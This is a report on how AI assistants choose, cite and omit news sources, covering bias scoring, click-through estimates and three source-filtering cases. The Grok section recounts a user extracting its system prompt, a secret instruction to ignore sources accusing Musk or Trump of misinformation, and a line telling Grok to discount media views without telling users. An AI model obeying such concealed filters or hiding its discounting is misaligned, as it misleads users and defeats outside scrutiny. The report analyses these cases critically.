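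Political leaning is harder to score than credibility. Media Bias/Fact Check assesses the outlets themselves, but Yang used scores based on their audiences. A site's score runs from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to +1, if only Republicans did. An outlet with careful, neutral articles can get a left-leaning score because more Democrats share it. PBS, the outlet Gemini used most in the Senate study, counts as left-leaning on this scale.

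The results also depend on where researchers draw the line between left and centre, which Yang put at −0.33. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, used the same audience scores and reported a strong liberal bias in the sources that OpenAI's search models cited. The most cited source was the fact-checking site PolitiFact, whose score of about −0.3 would count as centre under Yang's rule. The left-leaning pattern remained when the researchers removed PolitiFact.

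PolitiFact was prominent because DeVerna and colleagues asked the models to judge claims that PolitiFact had already checked, so its articles were often the best evidence available. If fact-checking sites have mostly Democratic readers, an assistant that does this task well will get a left-leaning score. Results in other audits also depend on the queries, and on which sources exist and which the assistant can open. The chatbots NewsGuard tested cited left-leaning pink slime in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning pink slime in 11.9%, but its analysts noted that the left-leaning sites had published far more often.

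Studies can also seem to contradict each other because they use different baselines. In Yang's data, right-leaning outlets received at most 1.2% of any company's news citations, compared with 14.5% to 26.3% for left-leaning outlets. Yet Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited more right-leaning and centrist sources, and fewer left-leaning ones, than ordinary Google results did. Both findings can be true if AI answers cite more left-leaning than right-leaning sources, but by a smaller margin than ordinary search results do. A finding of bias is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor says what an unbiased selection would have contained. The standard could be equal numbers from each side, the mix in ordinary search results, or the mix among accurate sources, and an assistant could meet one while failing the other two.

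### What a citation is worth in visitors

A citation in an AI answer brings fewer visitors than a place in ordinary search results, because many people read the answer without clicking further. Aral and colleagues cite a July 2025 Pew Research Center analysis of Americans' Google use, which found that people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to a results page with an AI summary and in 15% of visits to a page without one. They also cite another analysis, which found that a median of 80% of searches with a summary ended without a click, compared with 60% of searches without one.

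The summaries may not have caused all the difference. In 2025, Google showed summaries for 60% of queries phrased as questions but for only 12% of those that named a website the user wanted to reach. People looking for a particular website are almost certain to click, while those who ask for a simple fact may never have intended to. To isolate the effect of the summaries, researchers have to hide them from randomly chosen users.

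Pew's figures are shares of visits to Google, whereas the position effects in the section on search engines were shares of clicks. A site can keep its share of clicks and still lose half its visitors if searchers click half as often. To estimate visitors, we need both:

Visitors per 1,000 searches = 1,000 × share of searches with a click × the site's share of those clicks

In the browser experiment by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, the first result received 43% of clicks, and swapping it with the third result cut its share to about 16%. The first four rows below follow from Pew's figures if each search leads to at most one click and a summary doesn't change how clicks are divided among the ordinary results. The fifth row assumes that 10 in every 1,000 people click a link inside the answer, which is an invented figure, and that four cited sites share those clicks equally.

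| Position of the source | Calculation | Visitors per 1,000 searches |
|---|---|---|
| First in the results, no AI summary | 1,000 × 0.15 × 0.43 | 65 |
| Same page moved to third, no AI summary | 1,000 × 0.15 × 0.16 | 24 |
| First in the results, below an AI summary | 1,000 × 0.08 × 0.43 | 34 |
| Same page moved to third, below an AI summary | 1,000 × 0.08 × 0.16 | 13 |
| Cited in the answer, not in the results | 10 ÷ 4 | 2 or 3 |
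| Omitted from the answer and the results | 0 | 0 |

On these numbers, a site at the top of the ordinary results loses nearly half its visitors when a summary appears above it. Being cited in the summary makes little difference by comparison. Even if people clicked cited links twice as often as assumed, a citation would bring only five visitors. A chatbot shows no ordinary results below its answer, so it sends no visitors to a site it omits and few to a site it cites.

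For now, most news publishers would lose few visitors if every chatbot ignored them. In a February 2026 Pew survey that Novaknown cites, 13% of American adults said they used chatbots to get news. In the exposure formula, r is small for a publisher whose readers mostly arrive by other routes. Publishers could lose more visitors if AI answers in search left them out, because AI Overviews appeared for 67% of the queries that Aral and colleagues ran for the United States in 2025, up from 42% a year earlier.

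### Losing influence over the answer

When an AI assistant omits a source, the source loses visitors, but the larger loss is that fewer people read what it reports. Suppose 1,000 people read an answer that relies on a medical study. Only two or three may open the study, but all 1,000 can read its finding in the answer. If the assistant omits the study and no other source reports the finding, the journal loses those two or three visitors, and none of the 1,000 people see the finding in the answer.

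Demotion in a list of results is milder than omission from an assistant's answer, because anyone who scrolls can still see the title of a low-ranked page. If that title contradicts the ones above it, the reader can see that people disagree. A single answer can leave out the disagreement. That is welcome when the missing page is an advertisement for the cancer diet. When experts are divided, though, the reader may think the matter is settled, and has no reason to search for a view they don't know exists.

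An omitted source, such as a study, can still influence the answer if the Associated Press reported on it or the model learned about it in training. An assistant can also use a page without citing it, or cite a page that doesn't support the statement next to it. Citation counts measure only credit, so influence needs to be measured separately.

The experiment by DeVerna and colleagues shows how much the supplied pages can change an answer. They asked 15 models to place political claims on PolitiFact's six-point scale, which runs from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and scored the models from 0 to 1 on how well they reproduced PolitiFact's verdicts. Standard models relying on training alone scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3. GPT-4o reached 0.90 when the researchers added summaries of PolitiFact's articles to the question. The summaries included the verdicts, so a model only had to find the right one and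 copy it. The test is therefore good evidence of how closely a model follows its sources, but weak evidence of how well it checks facts. Someone who controlled those sources could have steered the models towards wrong verdicts just as easily, unless the models detected a conflict with their training.

Citations seem to reassure readers rather than prompt them to check the sources. In a large experiment that Aral and colleagues describe, adding links and citations to AI answers increased people's trust in them, even when the links were wrong or invented. The increase was larger among people with less education and those who didn't work in technology. Links can therefore add credibility to an answer based on poorly chosen sources, as long as few readers open them and discover the problem.

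Comparisons between AI answers and lists of results point to a similar risk. In two randomised experiments that Aral and colleagues summarise, people using an AI search tool finished their tasks in half the time and made fewer searches. They were about as accurate as people using ordinary search when the AI was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong. In other experiments, people who used a chatbot asked for and read a narrower range of views, and an opinionated chatbot tended to reinforce what they already believed. Results also vary by task. Zhang and colleagues cite one study in which AI search did better than ordinary search on complex decisions, and another in which people using ordinary search were better at working out where a photograph had been taken.

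If users objected to poor sources, developers would have a commercial reason to choose better ones. Yang looked for this in 1,534 cases where people chose between two AI answers that both cited news. They tended to choose the longer answer, and their choice had no statistically significant association with the political leaning or quality of the cited outlets. People might care more if answers identified who was behind each source, but the chatbots in NewsGuard's audit did this in only one of 168 answers.

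## Three AI services that filtered their sources: Grok, an Icelandic public service and NewsGuard AI

Outsiders can rarely tell why an AI assistant left out a source. They know more about three cases from 2025 and 2026, because users found the instruction in one, researchers published the prompt in another, and a company announced its rule in the third.

### Grok's instructions about Musk, Trump and the media

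Like other developers, Elon Musk's company xAI gives its assistant, Grok, a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's question. In February 2025 a user asked Grok to print the instructions it followed when finding sources for the question "Who is the biggest disinformation spreader on X?" According to eWeek, one instruction was to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

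Screenshots appeared on X on 23 February, and xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied the same day. He said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved and that xAI had reversed it as soon as users pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) also reported the reversal that day. xAI did not say when the employee had added the line, but Grok 3, the affected version, had been out for less than a week.

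The instruction filtered out pages for what they said about two people, one of whom owned the company, so Grok could still use a newspaper's articles on other subjects. The excluded articles were some of the most relevant evidence for the question that exposed the instruction. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* reports that the user who posted the screenshots still briefly got Grok to criticise both men. Nobody has measured how many ordinary answers the instruction changed.

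In early July 2025 xAI changed how Grok should treat journalism in general. Willison (2026), a software developer's weblog, preserves the wording. For questions about current events, xAI told Grok to look for sources representing all parties but "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and added that there was "no need to repeat this to the user". Grok could still cite a newspaper, so this was not exclusion, but the answer would not have told readers that Grok was discounting the newspaper's views. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that an earlier version only warned Grok against deferring automatically to mainstream media.

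Users were soon complaining that Grok had moved to the right, and one reported an answer against electing more Democrats that cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. A single answer proves little, but the New York Times could run a proper comparison because xAI had published its prompts. Outsiders could not have done this with an assistant whose instructions were secret. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how the newspaper put the old prompts back into Grok one at a time and asked 41 political questions under each. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half the answers to the right, particularly on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues. The test scored answers, not sources, and xAI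 had changed several lines of the prompt, so the results can't isolate the effect of the line about the media.

Published prompts can also be incomplete. That same week Grok began posting antisemitic messages, and xAI blamed an instruction about not being afraid to offend people. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, could not find that text in the history of the published prompts, which xAI updated by hand. The new Grok 4 also sometimes searched X for Musk's opinion when users asked for its view on a controversial subject, though no written instruction told it to. xAI said the model had identified xAI as its maker and inferred that it should agree with the company.

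One of the fixes was another source filter. Grok had picked up an offensive nickname for itself from a viral joke, so on 15 July xAI instructed it not to trust outside sources about its own identity, behaviour or preferences, and to avoid searching for them. This would exclude the joke, but also any newspaper report on what Grok had done the week before. xAI explained this instruction publicly, unlike the one in February.

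### Iceland's vetted archive and the open web

The University of Iceland runs Evrópuvefur, a website that answers the public's questions about the European Union. Iceland's foreign ministry pays for it but has no say over the answers. The university was preparing to relaunch it with an AI model for a referendum, scheduled for 29 August 2026, on whether to resume talks about joining the EU. Before the launch, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues tested two ways of supplying the model with sources (*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, 2026).

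They generated 287 questions from material in the Icelandic debate, and Google's Gemini answered each one twice. The first time it could use only Evrópuvefur's archive, about 670 articles that experts had written between 2011 and 2013. The other time it ran its own web searches, with instructions to prefer reputable sites. Five reviewers then made 551 evaluations of 449 answers, judging each on seven yes-or-no criteria and flagging any source they considered unfit. The reviewers, described in the paper as experts, were paid social science students, from bachelor's to PhD level, with a background in European affairs.

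| Result | Archive | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answers reviewed | 262 | 187 |
| Addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Had at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |
| Publishable with minor edits | 52.4% | 67.3% |
| Publishable with minor edits, counting only those that addressed the question | 87% | 72% |

The archive's main weakness was coverage. Of the 179 questions that reviewers saw in both versions, 82 were answered only by the web version and 8 only by the archive version. When the model found nothing suitable in the archive, its reply usually stated this. Such replies were scored as failures, but they are a good kind of failure for a public service before a referendum. When the archive did cover the subject, reviewers were more willing to publish its answers than those from the web, though this compares different sets of questions.

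The two percentages for flagged sources are not comparable. Editors had already approved the archive articles, so reviewers could flag those only as out of date. Reviewers could flag web pages as untrustworthy or irrelevant, and they chose "untrustworthy" for 87 of the 110 web flags.

The web answers cited nearly six sources each, and reviewers flagged about 10% of all citations. Their comments objected most often to partisan outlets and opinion pieces, but many reviewers wanted the original document instead of a report about it, and a few flagged Wikipedia or a broken link. The 35% figure therefore doesn't mean that a third of the web answers contained misinformation. One reviewer noted that a page flagged in one answer was a good source in another, where the question was what people were saying. Two reviewers independently flagged a source in only six answers, so the study can't show how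 far they would have agreed. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that specialists in EU affairs might lean towards the EU, which could affect which outlets they trust.

Readers would have had trouble spotting the weak sources from the answers alone. Answers with flagged sources were not significantly worse at addressing the question, staying on topic or avoiding invented facts, and they read about as well. Reviewers considered them less publishable, at 47% against 81% for other answers, but the reviewers had looked at the sources.

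A service could use the archive when it contains an answer and the web when it doesn't. Nearly every question would then get an answer. On these figures, about half the answers would come from the web, and if 35% of those had a source that a reviewer would flag, roughly 18% of all answers would have one. The service would still need to update the archive, since an article from 2013 can give a definite answer that is no longer true.

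### Why the list of trusted sites had so little effect

The web version's prompt contained a list of nearly 100 trusted domains, which the researchers took from an Icelandic fact-checking project. To test its effect, they had Gemini answer the 287 questions with and without the list in the prompt. Listed domains received 21% of citations with the list and 12% without it.

Some of this weakness is inherent in prompts. The model can cite only what its searches find, and a preference in the prompt doesn't put a listed site into the results. This prompt also let the model use other reputable sources when the listed ones did not cover something, so a model could follow it and still go outside the list most of the time.

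The list also fitted the questions badly. It was mostly EU institutions, governments, statistics offices and international organisations. Its news section included only two Icelandic outlets, both publishing in English, although the questions came from a debate in Icelandic. It left out RÚV, which is the public broadcaster and Iceland's most widely used news source, and Vísir, a large news site. These two supplied 157 of the roughly 930 citations that counted as off the list. So the 21% measures adherence to this particular list, and a higher figure would not necessarily have meant better sources.

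If the university had enforced the list strictly, it would have excluded RÚV altogether. It would have kept the Irish branch of the European Movement, which campaigns for European integration, because the list counted it as a reputable news outlet. When a model follows such a prompt only partly, both the mistakes and the good choices in the list have less effect.

RÚV's results show how unstable prompt steering can be. The model never cited RÚV in the 287 web answers prepared for the reviewers. In the later test of the list, it cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without. Both sets of answers came from the same model, questions and search tool, and nearly the same prompt. But the runs took place a few days apart, and the later test required the model to give its citations in a fixed format instead of writing them at the end of the answer. Either difference might explain the change.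 Whichever it was, it affected RÚV's citations far more than the list did, so a developer can't assume that a prompt tested in one set-up will have the same effect in another.

Every Vísir page that reviewers called untrustworthy was an opinion piece sent in by a member of the public. Vísir publishes these pieces separately from its news, but a list of domains has to accept or reject both unless somebody writes a rule for each section of the site.

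### NewsGuard AI's approved list

NewsGuard launched a chatbot on 23 June 2026. NewsGuard (2026) says in its announcement that the chatbot answers only from the 12,000 news and information sources it considers reliable, out of more than 36,000 it has rated. According to NewsGuard's description of the service, the company excludes any site that scores below 60 out of 100, promotes provably false claims or belongs to a hostile foreign power. The rule about false claims matters because a site can score 60 or higher and still be inaccurate.

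NewsGuard's chief operating officer, Matt Skibinski, explained the process to the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site. The chatbot runs a web search and passes only articles from approved sites to a commercial AI model, which Skibinski declined to name. The filtering therefore doesn't depend on the model following the list, whereas it did with Gemini in Iceland. The model also receives 41 editorial instructions and can draw on NewsGuard's catalogue of 64,000 false claims with rebuttals. It still retains what it learned in training, so NewsGuard is too confident in promising that no Russian or Chinese hoaxes will get into the answers.

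The chatbot costs $6 a month, and NewsGuard shares the revenue equally with the publishers it cites. Only two of the outlets NewsGuard informed in advance wanted to opt out (Stelter, *This chatbot wants to solve AI’s news problem*). By late September the chatbot had reached France, Italy, Germany, Austria and Britain, but NewsGuard had not disclosed what a publisher earns per citation (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries*). NewsGuard calls it the first chatbot of its kind, although ChatEurope was already drawing its answers from the articles of 15 partner organisations in July 2025 (The Next Web, 2025). ChatEurope relied on its partners' own work rather than on ratings of other people's work.

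An approved list of 12,000 sites still leaves out many sources. Newsmax, The Federalist, the Daily Wire and the state-owned China Daily all score below 60, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models*. The list also omits sites that NewsGuard has never rated, whatever their quality. Paywalled articles are also excluded, even those from sites with a perfect score.

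The Washington Free Beacon tried the chatbot in its first week and published the results in *A Media Watchdog Released An AI ‘Fact-Checker’*. Asked how many sexes there are, the chatbot cited an essay in the Huffington Post, which scores 87.5, but no article defending the view that there are two. The Wall Street Journal, which scores 100, had published one by two biologists. Skibinski said a paywall may have kept it out. The chatbot also confused a lawyer named Dan Morenoff with a sociologist named Jeffrey Morenoff, the kind of error that good sources don't prevent. The Free Beacon chose the questions and disputes its own NewsGuard rating, so these few examples can't establish an error rate. Skibinski said the chatbot wasn't perfect but did much better than general chatbots on factual questions in the company's own tests.

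### What an outside test would need to measure

NewsGuard's main evidence for an approved list is its own audits, in which leading chatbots repeated false claims about controversial news 35% of the time. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that those audits use prompts from NewsGuard's database of false claims. NewsGuard AI can consult the company's catalogue of such claims while it answers, so the same audit would give it an unfair advantage over other chatbots. A fair test would use claims that NewsGuard has not yet investigated, including some only a few hours old.

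It would also have to separate the effect of the approved list from the effect of everything else NewsGuard added. The cleanest way is to give the same model the same questions with and without the list, and then with and without the catalogue. A buyer could learn from a comparison with ChatGPT or Claude which product is better, but not whether the filter was the reason.

The third thing to count is how often the assistant fails to answer. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* records whether an answer rebuts a false claim, repeats it or fails to respond. Like the Icelandic archive, an assistant with few sources could repeat very little misinformation because it answers very little. Testers should therefore report unanswered questions separately, and include questions on local news and specialist subjects, where an approved list is most likely to have gaps. On disputed questions, they would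 need reviewers with different politics to judge whether an answer left out a serious view. They should also check that the cited articles support the answer.

The test would have to be fairly large, because general chatbots can already do well on false stories, as they did when NPR tested them on foreign propaganda. Suppose a model fails on 25% of questions without the list and on 15% with it. Testers would need about 250 questions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, or somewhat fewer if both versions got the same questions.

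### Who chose, and what users lost

| | Grok, February 2025 | Evrópuvefur's archive | NewsGuard AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | One employee, according to xAI | The service's editors | NewsGuard's journalists |
| Criterion | What a page said about Musk and Trump | Expert articles approved for the service | A score of at least 60, no promotion of false claims, no hostile state owner |
| What people could see | The instruction, if they got Grok to print it | The cited articles, and usually a notice when the archive had no answer | The criteria, scores and citations, but not the articles left out |
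| What users lost | Evidence about two powerful people | Answers to about half the questions | Low-rated, unrated and paywalled sources |

Grok had the worst criterion of the three but was corrected fastest, because users could read the instruction and object to it. They had to suspect something first, though, because Grok's answer to a question about disinformation would have looked ordinary. Only users of the Icelandic archive were regularly told that the filter had left them without an answer. NewsGuard AI publishes its rule, but an answer written from the approved articles can look complete even when the best article was behind a paywall.

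Prompts and approved lists also need different kinds of checking. Anyone can read an approved list and notice that RÚV is missing. To learn what a prompt does, a developer has to ask hundreds of questions and count the citations, then repeat the count whenever the model or output format changes. But a prompt is much easier to alter. One employee could change what Grok ignored by adding a single line, whereas NewsGuard has been rating sites since 2018.

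## Perceived bias and backlash

People who call a filter biased may mean that it affects one side more than the other, or that the company applies it unfairly. Whether people believe the filter is unfair is a separate question, and that belief can persist whatever the company does. Critics and companies often treat evidence on one of these three questions as if it settled another.

### When a neutral rule hits one side harder

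Suppose a service suspends one in ten of the accounts that often link to unreliable sites, regardless of their users' politics. If 40% of one party's users and 10% of the other's often share such links, the service will suspend 4% of the first group and 1% of the second, so the first party's users will be four times as likely to lose their accounts.

*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh 2024) examines 9,000 Twitter accounts that had shared election hashtags in October 2020, half of them #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. But the Trump group had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites, which could explain the gap without any political bias in Twitter's policies.

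The researchers had eight professional fact-checkers rate the quality of 60 sites, divided equally between mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news. Politically balanced groups of laypeople then rated the same sites. The fourfold difference appeared with both sets of ratings. Conservatives also shared more low-quality news in seven other datasets, which covered 2016 to 2023 and included people from 16 countries.

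The study shows that a neutral rule could have produced the gap in suspensions, but it doesn't show that Twitter's rules were neutral. Twitter also suspends accounts for reasons unrelated to news links, and the period included the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021. Mosleh and colleagues accept that their analysis doesn't rule out bias, and argue only that unequal penalties are not evidence of it.

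Reason, a libertarian magazine, expected its readers to object that "misinformation" is a contested label. If fact-checkers lean left, their ratings will make conservatives look worse. The balanced panels only partly answer that objection, because people in both parties may distrust a site just because they haven't heard of it, and a low-rated site can still publish accurate articles.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, used Community Notes on individual posts instead of site ratings. Between January 2023 and June 2024, Republicans wrote 69.8% of the posts that received a note rated helpful, 2.3 times as many as Democrats. Posting volume doesn't explain the difference, since Democrats posted more than Republicans in a separate sample of posts.

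The 2.3 figure combines two differences. Volunteers proposed 1.5 times as many notes on Republicans' posts, and a note on a Republican's post was 1.5 times as likely to be rated helpful. The first difference could arise because partisan volunteers looked harder for mistakes on the other side. Partisanship can't easily explain the second, because raters with different views had to agree that a note was helpful. Mosleh and Rand worked on both studies, however, so one is not an independent check on the other.

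Agreement between the parties makes a rating harder to dismiss as one side's opinion, but both sides can be wrong. The company's choice of what to penalise also affects the imbalance. Among posts with helpful notes, Republicans wrote 81.9% of those on health but 63.7% of those on the economy. A platform that acted only on health claims would therefore penalise Republicans more disproportionately than one that acted only on economic claims, even if neither made mistakes.

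Using an AI model to filter sources does not guarantee neutrality. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models recognised 19.2% of far-left articles but only 2.0% of far-right ones.

### Facebook's exemptions for publishers

Unfair application is harder to study because outsiders rarely see how a company makes exceptions. *Political Influences on Content Policy*, an internal memo that a departing Facebook employee wrote in late 2020, gives some examples. Facebook reserved the right to exempt a source from "repeat offender" status and the demotion that came with it.

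In early 2020 Facebook's public policy team, which deals with governments, challenged several of these designations. Most involved large conservative publishers, including Breitbart and PragerU, and according to the memo Facebook overturned many of the designations. One request called a publisher "extremely sensitive" and warned that the publisher had already complained publicly about bias against conservatives.

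The politics of these publishers proves little by itself. Even under a fair process, conservative publishers would bring most of the appeals if they received most of the strikes. The reasons for the exemptions are more damaging, because a publisher's readiness to make trouble has nothing to do with whether its articles were false, and a small site with the same record would have had less to threaten Facebook with.

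The memo is one employee's account, and it doesn't establish how many of the original designations were correct. In one case it describes, from 2019, the complaint had some merit. A fact-checker had rated an anti-abortion group's video false, and Republican senators objected. Facebook then declared the video ineligible for fact-checking under a draft policy it apparently never released. The International Fact-Checking Network upheld the rating but found that the fact-check should have disclosed its authors' links to advocacy groups. Facebook could have asked for that disclosure and left the rating in place.

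Fear of complaints also affected what Facebook chose to demote. In July 2020 it rejected changes to its group recommendations because the resulting loss of reach might lead to accusations of "shadow-banning", or secret demotion, during the election campaign. So conservatives may well have received both more penalties than liberals and more exemptions.

### Suspicions of secret demotion

Most people never see such memos, so they have to guess. In June 2020, Pew Research Center (2020) found that 37% of American adults thought it very likely, and 36% somewhat likely, that social media sites intentionally censored political views they found objectionable. Among Republicans, 90% thought this at least somewhat likely.

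Far fewer people believe it has happened to them. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an advocacy group, surveyed just over 1,000 American social media users, and 9.2% said a platform had shadowbanned them in the past year, according to MediaPost's *Almost 10% Of Social Media Users Suspect They Were Shadowbanned*. CDT reports that these users were disproportionately male, Republican, Hispanic or non-cisgender. Their most common explanation, given by 39%, was their political views. These breakdowns are imprecise because they cover only about a hundred people.

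Users have few good ways to check whether a platform has demoted their posts. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) cites a survey in which 44% of those who suspected a shadowban had inferred it from a drop in engagement, and 42% had looked for their posts from a second account. A second account can provide evidence, but a drop in engagement is a poor sign because it happens to everyone.

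Suppose a platform secretly demotes 20 of 1,000 accounts, and all 20 lose engagement. If 10% of the other 980 have a similar drop for other reasons, that adds 98 accounts. Only 20 of the 118 accounts with a drop, or 17%, were demoted. Even if all 118 owners reason carefully about their own numbers, most of those who suspect they were demoted will be wrong.

On Reddit, researchers could check whether users who suspected they had been shadowbanned were right. Reddit shadowbans some users by hiding everything they post without telling them, and a bot on the forum r/ShadowBan tells anyone who posts there whether they have been shadowbanned. Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari (2023), in *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories*, counted 94,173 such posts over a decade, and in 96.6% of cases Reddit had not shadowbanned the user. When they asked 500 users why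 they suspected a shadowban, the most common reason was getting less engagement than expected.

Some users who wrongly suspected a shadowban had noticed that a post or comment had disappeared, which can happen without one. The bot checks only for complete concealment, so we can't use this result to estimate how often people are wrong about partial demotion on other sites.

Platforms' denials can be wrong too. Twitter said it did not shadowban and sometimes blamed bugs when users' profiles became hard to find. Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020), in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, examined more than 2.5 million profiles and found that bugs were a statistically unlikely explanation. The restrictions seemed to cluster among users who interacted with one another, whereas random bugs should have affected scattered users. This clustering doesn't show a political motive, since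 restricting a group of spammers would also produce it.

### Disagreement that better fact-checking won't remove

If people objected to filtering only because they disagreed about the facts, more convincing fact-checks would reduce the conflict. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, tested whether this was the only reason with 1,120 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2021. Each participant saw two political headlines, one that suited each party, and learned that fact-checkers had found both false.

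| Response to a false headline | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The platform should remove it | 69% | 34% |
| Would report it as harmful | 49% | 27% |
| Removing it would be censorship | 29% | 65% |

Participants still rated about a fifth of the headlines as accurate, but the gap between the parties was just as large among those who agreed that a headline was false.

Party loyalty explains little of the gap, which mostly reflects disagreement about whether platforms should remove false political claims at all. Republicans were equally unwilling to remove false headlines that helped their side and those that hurt it. Democrats showed some favouritism, with 75% wanting to remove false headlines that suited Republicans and 64% wanting to remove those that suited Democrats.

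These preferences may change. Appel and colleagues cite research from about fifteen years earlier in which Democrats were the stronger defenders of free speech. The researchers asked only about removal, and they suggest that milder measures, such as demotion, might attract more agreement.

A survey by the Institute for Governance and Civics (2026) at Florida State University gives that idea some support. The institute asked whether free speech could exist on platforms that don't promote every person's view. In 2022, 73% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans said it could. By 2025 the Republican share had risen to 60%, which halved the gap between the parties to 12 points. Republicans may have become more comfortable with demotion in principle, or they may have trusted the platforms more after Elon Musk bought Twitter and after Meta abandoned fact-checking in the United States.

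### When censorship creates demand

A ban backfires if it draws more people to the banned material than it turns away. The several platform cases that look like backfires at first all have other explanations.

Engagement in antivaccine groups rose after Facebook's removals, but vaccines had just become available, which could also explain the rise. After YouTube demoted conspiracy videos, Reddit users posted more links to conspiracy-heavy channels, though they may have been sharing those channels' milder videos. Community Notes that appeared very late seemed to attract extra views, perhaps the clearest sign of curiosity, but only to posts that hardly anyone was still viewing.

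The EU's ban on RT and Sputnik had no such effect in the Facebook groups that researchers followed. Nextdoor users showed even less interest in hidden comments. In the first of the two trials by Grüning and Katsaros, users could switch from "Filter Comments" to "All Comments" under any affected post, but did so in fewer than 1% of the cases in which the option appeared. Some may have overlooked it, and few people seek out insulting comments from their neighbours.

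As with Facebook's policies, the difference probably depends on how much people wanted the material and how easily they could find more. It also depends on whether they know that something is missing, since people who never learn about a demotion can't become curious because of it. Secrecy should therefore reduce this kind of backlash, though it also encourages suspicion.

A ban can also damage trust in whoever imposes it without increasing demand for the banned source. In one survey, Europeans who were reminded of the RT ban rated the EU's commitment to free speech slightly lower. The survey did not measure whether the reminder made them look for RT. To find out, researchers would have to tell a random half of participants about a ban and then record what both halves searched for.

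### Political slant in AI answers

Research on perceived bias in AI assistants has mostly been about what they write. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had 24 models answer 30 political questions and showed Americans pairs of answers without naming the models. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations, and that members of both parties considered nearly all the models biased towards Democratic views.

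Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest. Participants couldn't have been reacting to the companies' reputations. Hall reports in *AI’s Political Architecture* that when the researchers repeated the exercise with newer models in late summer 2025, Grok scored as the most left-leaning.

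These judgements concern answers to questions of value, such as whether to keep the death penalty, so there is no correct answer to compare them with. On factual questions, people might see an accurate answer as slanted. Hall told Harrison that what users consider neutral may not always be factually correct.

The Washington Post used the same set of questions in June 2026 but judged the answers itself. A reporter checked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. Google's gave both sides more than 90% of the time. Even Arya, a model from the right-wing social network Gab, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

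The Post had told the models to use at most 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test on two of the models and removed the restrictions in stages.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5: left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8: left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43.3% |
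| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

One of the fringe questions was whether America should conquer territory for its resources, and the Post counted yes as the right-leaning answer. Most Republicans would probably answer no, so a model that also answers no isn't showing much bias against them.

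The headline figure of 80% is therefore weak evidence about ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. But an answer can mention both sides and still favour one. Under the last set of conditions, the essay found at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's. AI models scored the answers, with some checks by hand, and Hall warns that models' ratings of slant often differ from people's.

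### Whether anyone notices a missing source

Neither the survey experiment nor the Post's test changed the sources behind an answer, so they can't show whether source selection caused the slant. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that a short instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans. A developer may therefore be able to make its assistant seem fairer without changing the sources it reads.

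Readers seem to pay little attention even to the sources they can see, judging by the choices between AI answers that Yang analysed. Researchers could test this directly by keeping an answer's wording the same and varying the outlets it cites, then telling some readers which sources the assistant had left out.

Readers can sometimes notice a missing argument. In the survey experiment, one model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued against the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and people rated the answer as left-leaning. Most Americans already know the arguments about the death penalty, but someone asking about an unfamiliar drug has no comparable way to tell that the assistant left out a relevant trial.

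Noticing a missing source is even harder, because another source may make the same argument. The user would have to know the source existed, search for it separately or get a notice from the service. People learned that Grok was ignoring certain sources only when a user got it to print its instructions.

Everyday complaints are therefore a poor measure of how fair an assistant's filter is. A badly chosen block list could go unnoticed for months and then cause an outcry when somebody published it. Meanwhile, as on Reddit, many people may suspect filtering that never happened. One conservative campaigner has already told Fox News that chatbots "disproportionately rely on left-wing media", and praised Grok for letting users see its sources. But users can't tell from a list of cited sources whether the assistant was instructed to ignore others.

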